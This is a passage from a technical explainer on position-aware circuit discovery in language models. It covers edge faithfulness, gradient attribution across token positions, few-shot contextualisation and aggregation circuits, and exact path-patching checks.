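On all three tasks, position-aware circuits reached high hard faithfulness with far fewer edges than circuits without positions. On the prompts about years, they needed orders of magnitude fewer. Part of this difference is guaranteed, because a circuit without positions must include each chosen edge at every position. If an edge is needed at only one position in a 12-token prompt, the circuit also includes 11 unnecessary copies. Circuits based on the schemas written with the mask were about as faithful as those based on human schemas.

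A faithful circuit reproduces the model's answers, including its wrong ones. The Winobias prompts include "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them", followed by a question about whom "she" refers to. Haklay and colleagues kept the prompts on which Llama-3-8B gave the wrong, stereotyped answer, here "nurse". Some small circuits often produced "doctor", which is correct but unfaithful to the model. Larger circuits gave the biased answer more often.

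The score also depends on which edges the experimenter keeps. Some researchers keep every outgoing edge of each component in the circuit instead of only the edges that the search selected. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. For a circuit with positions, only a test that keeps just the selected edges can show whether those edges are enough.

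### How one copying task uses its positions

Bayat Makou and colleagues wanted to know whether models use different circuits for rare and common tokens. They studied five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a copying task in which the prompt has the form "A B C D … A B C" and the model should predict D. They used ACDC to find 75 circuits, keeping or removing each edge at all positions together.

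As a check, they calculated a separate gradient score for each edge at each position. Depending on the model, 64 to 74% of the total absolute score was at the position where the model makes its prediction. The rest was at the four positions just before it, within the repeated part of the prompt.

They also measured how much would be lost by adding each edge's scores over positions. If $g_{e,t}$ is the score of edge $e$ at position $t$, one can write the lost share as

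$$1 - \frac{\sum_e \left| \sum_t g_{e,t} \right|}{\sum_e \sum_t |g_{e,t}|}.$$

The share lost to cancellation was 7 to 13%. This is a modest loss overall, but a single edge's entire score can cancel out. For example, if one edge scores +5 and −5 at two positions, and the absolute scores of all the others add up to 90 without any cancellation, only 10% of the total is lost, but the first edge's scores sum to zero.

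The figures don't show that final-position ablation captures about two-thirds of what the heads do on this task, mainly because the altered prompts differed from the originals only in the last five positions. Every score at the 17 earlier positions, which include the first "A B C D", was therefore exactly zero. If the models use the standard induction circuit, the prediction depends on the information the previous-token head writes at the first D. That information is the same in both prompts, so it gets no attribution, but replacing it with zeros or a mean could destroy the prediction.

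The percentages also cover edges from all components, including MLPs, and a signal that passes along several edges counts once at each. So even among positions with nonzero scores, the share at T may differ from the share of the effect that final-position ablation would measure.

The 7 to 13% figure covers opposing scores for the same edge at different positions. It is not the expected gap between final-position and all-position ablation, because a head has many outgoing edges, and their effects can also oppose each other or interact.

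The positions before T received 26 to 36% of the attribution even in a simple copying task, which shows that they matter. How much they matter would depend on the task, and researchers have found that they play a larger role in few-shot learning.

### A few-shot circuit built from positions

In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) looked for the connections between positions that Gemma-2 2B needs to learn a task from examples. The five tasks were copying a word, capitalising it, putting a verb in the past tense, naming a country's capital and naming an athlete's sport. Most of their prompts contained three or ten examples.

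The nodes in their circuits are parts of the prompt: each example's input, each example's answer and the separators, the last of which is at T. To ablate the edge from part A to part B, they replaced the keys and values that B read from A with those from a prompt of random words that had the same separators and number of tokens. They did this in every head and layer at once, while other positions still read A normally. Unlike attention knockout, this leaves A available to B, so B doesn't have to redistribute the attention that A would have received.

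They first kept only the edges needed for a simple account of few-shot learning, in which information moves from each input to its answer, and then from all the answers and the new query to T. They call the second step aggregation. With every other edge between different parts ablated, the model kept at least 85% of its normal accuracy on three tasks, but less than 60% on capitalisation and capitals.

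Letting information pass between the examples, which Bakalova and colleagues call contextualisation, recovered most of the loss. In most cases, each input needed information only from the previous input, or each answer only from the previous answer, though for capitalisation the answers needed information from all earlier answers. With ten examples, the circuits chosen for each task kept at least 90% of the full model's accuracy. Bakalova and colleagues chose them partly for their accuracy in this model, which could have inflated the result, but the same circuits also reached 90% in the 9-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2.

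They then replaced the information on particular edges to find out what each stage carries. In the aggregation stage, T could receive answers from different examples of the same task without hurting performance, so the edges carry information about the task rather than particular words. When the replacement examples had mismatched pairs, such as "France" with "London", performance collapsed on four tasks. On the sports task it stayed above 90% of normal, because a list of athletes and sports was enough even when the pairs were wrong.

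In the contextualisation stage, the edges mainly carried information about the kind of word to expect. On the capitals task, replacing the information passed from one answer to the next hurt performance significantly only if the replacement came from a word that wasn't a capital. Replacing the information passed from one input to the next hurt performance if the replacement came from a word that wasn't a country. On the past-tense and sports tasks, ablating the edges between inputs caused no statistically significant drop in performance.

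Contextualisation mattered more when examples were ambiguous. Some verbs, such as "put", have the same present and past forms, so an example with "put" fits both the past-tense task and simple copying. The table shows accuracy when seven of the ten examples were ambiguous.

| Edges kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All (full model) | 95% |
| All except those involving earlier separators | 85% |
| Aggregation only | 56% |
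| Aggregation, plus edges between neighbouring examples | 68% |
| Aggregation, plus a larger set of edges between examples and separators | 89.9% |

Aggregation alone had reached 93% on ordinary past-tense prompts, so the fall to 56% shows that T cannot easily resolve the conflict by itself. Further replacements showed that much of the conflict is resolved at the unambiguous examples. Accuracy dropped sharply when T received representations of those examples taken from a prompt without any ambiguous ones. Their normal representations must therefore include information from the ambiguous examples, which seems to help override the copying task.

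These results bear on the dispute over induction heads and function vector heads. Bakalova and colleagues used gradient scores and found that contextualisation happens mostly in the lower half of the layers and aggregation mostly in the middle and upper layers. At T, the ten strongest function vector heads for each task mainly attend to the examples' answers, so ablating these heads there would disrupt aggregation. Ablating the lower-layer heads only at T would leave their contributions to contextualisation intact. To measure those contributions, an experimenter would have to ablate the heads at the example inputs and answers.

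The aggregation stage also doesn't behave like standard induction. If T favoured examples similar to the query, replacing the queries or keys with those from other valid prompts should lower accuracy, but it barely changed. T could still find the answers by looking for tokens that follow a separator, a form of induction that ignores the content of the examples.

The position-level circuits combine all heads and layers, so they limit where information can travel but don't show which component moves it. The evidence also comes from only one model family, on tasks that it performs well.

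### Errors and exact checks

Gradient estimates can badly underestimate the effect of routes that pass through attention weights. In the idealised induction circuit, removing the previous-token head's record at position 3 lowers the key's score from 5 to 0 and the logit difference by 5.84. But the softmax is nearly flat at a score of 5, because position 3 already has 98% of the attention. The logit difference changes by only 0.155 per unit of score at that score, so the gradient estimate of the drop is $5 \times 0.155 = 0.78$.

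Kramár and colleagues found many errors of this kind among queries and keys in Pythia-12B. Their correction recomputes the softmax exactly and uses a gradient only for what follows, which takes less compute than two forward passes. Haklay and colleagues' formulas for cross-position edges do the same and would give the correct 5.84 for the induction head's key edge from position 3 to T. Their formula for same-position edges does not recompute the softmax exactly, so it would give 0.78 for the edge from the previous-token head into the induction head's key at position 3, and the search might add that edge late or omit it.

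Another error arises when a component's direct and indirect effects oppose each other, as in self-repair. If the direct effect is 1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.8, the total is 0.2, but overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 25% makes the estimated total zero. To reduce this error, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute estimates, which takes an extra backward pass for each layer.

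The graph can also be very large. For indirect-object prompts in one name order, it averages about 593,000 edges in GPT-2 small and 25.7 million in Llama-3-8B. The number of cross-position edges grows roughly with the square of the prompt's length. By the rules above, GPT-2 small has 39,312 of them on a 14-token prompt and would have about 216 million on a 1,000-token prompt. Grouping the tokens into spans makes the final graph smaller, but the program still has to score the token-level edges first.

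A search can also return different circuits that work equally well. When Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the search in Pythia-1.4B with tokens of similar frequency, two circuits shared only about 32% of their combined attention edges. Yet circuits found with different kinds of tokens performed the same task on one another's prompts. An edge missing from one circuit may therefore still carry information in the full model. Repeating the search and keeping the edges found in most runs gives a more stable result.

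Gradient scores are best used to decide what to test next. Before claiming that a head acts through a particular earlier position, the experimenter should confirm the edge by exact path patching at that position. This matters most for edges into queries and keys, edges near the cutoff, and edges whose score comes from a span of several tokens. Checking 100 edges between heads on 200 pairs of prompts takes 20,000 tests, compared with about 80 million for every such edge in the GPT-2 small example.

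Checking only the highest-scoring edges removes false positives but cannot find the routes that the gradient missed. Kramár and colleagues suggest also patching random groups of components with low estimated effects. If a group has a large effect, the experimenter can divide it and test the parts. The same check works for edges. If ablating a head at earlier positions has a large effect that the circuit doesn't explain, groups of the head's edges at those positions are a good place to start.
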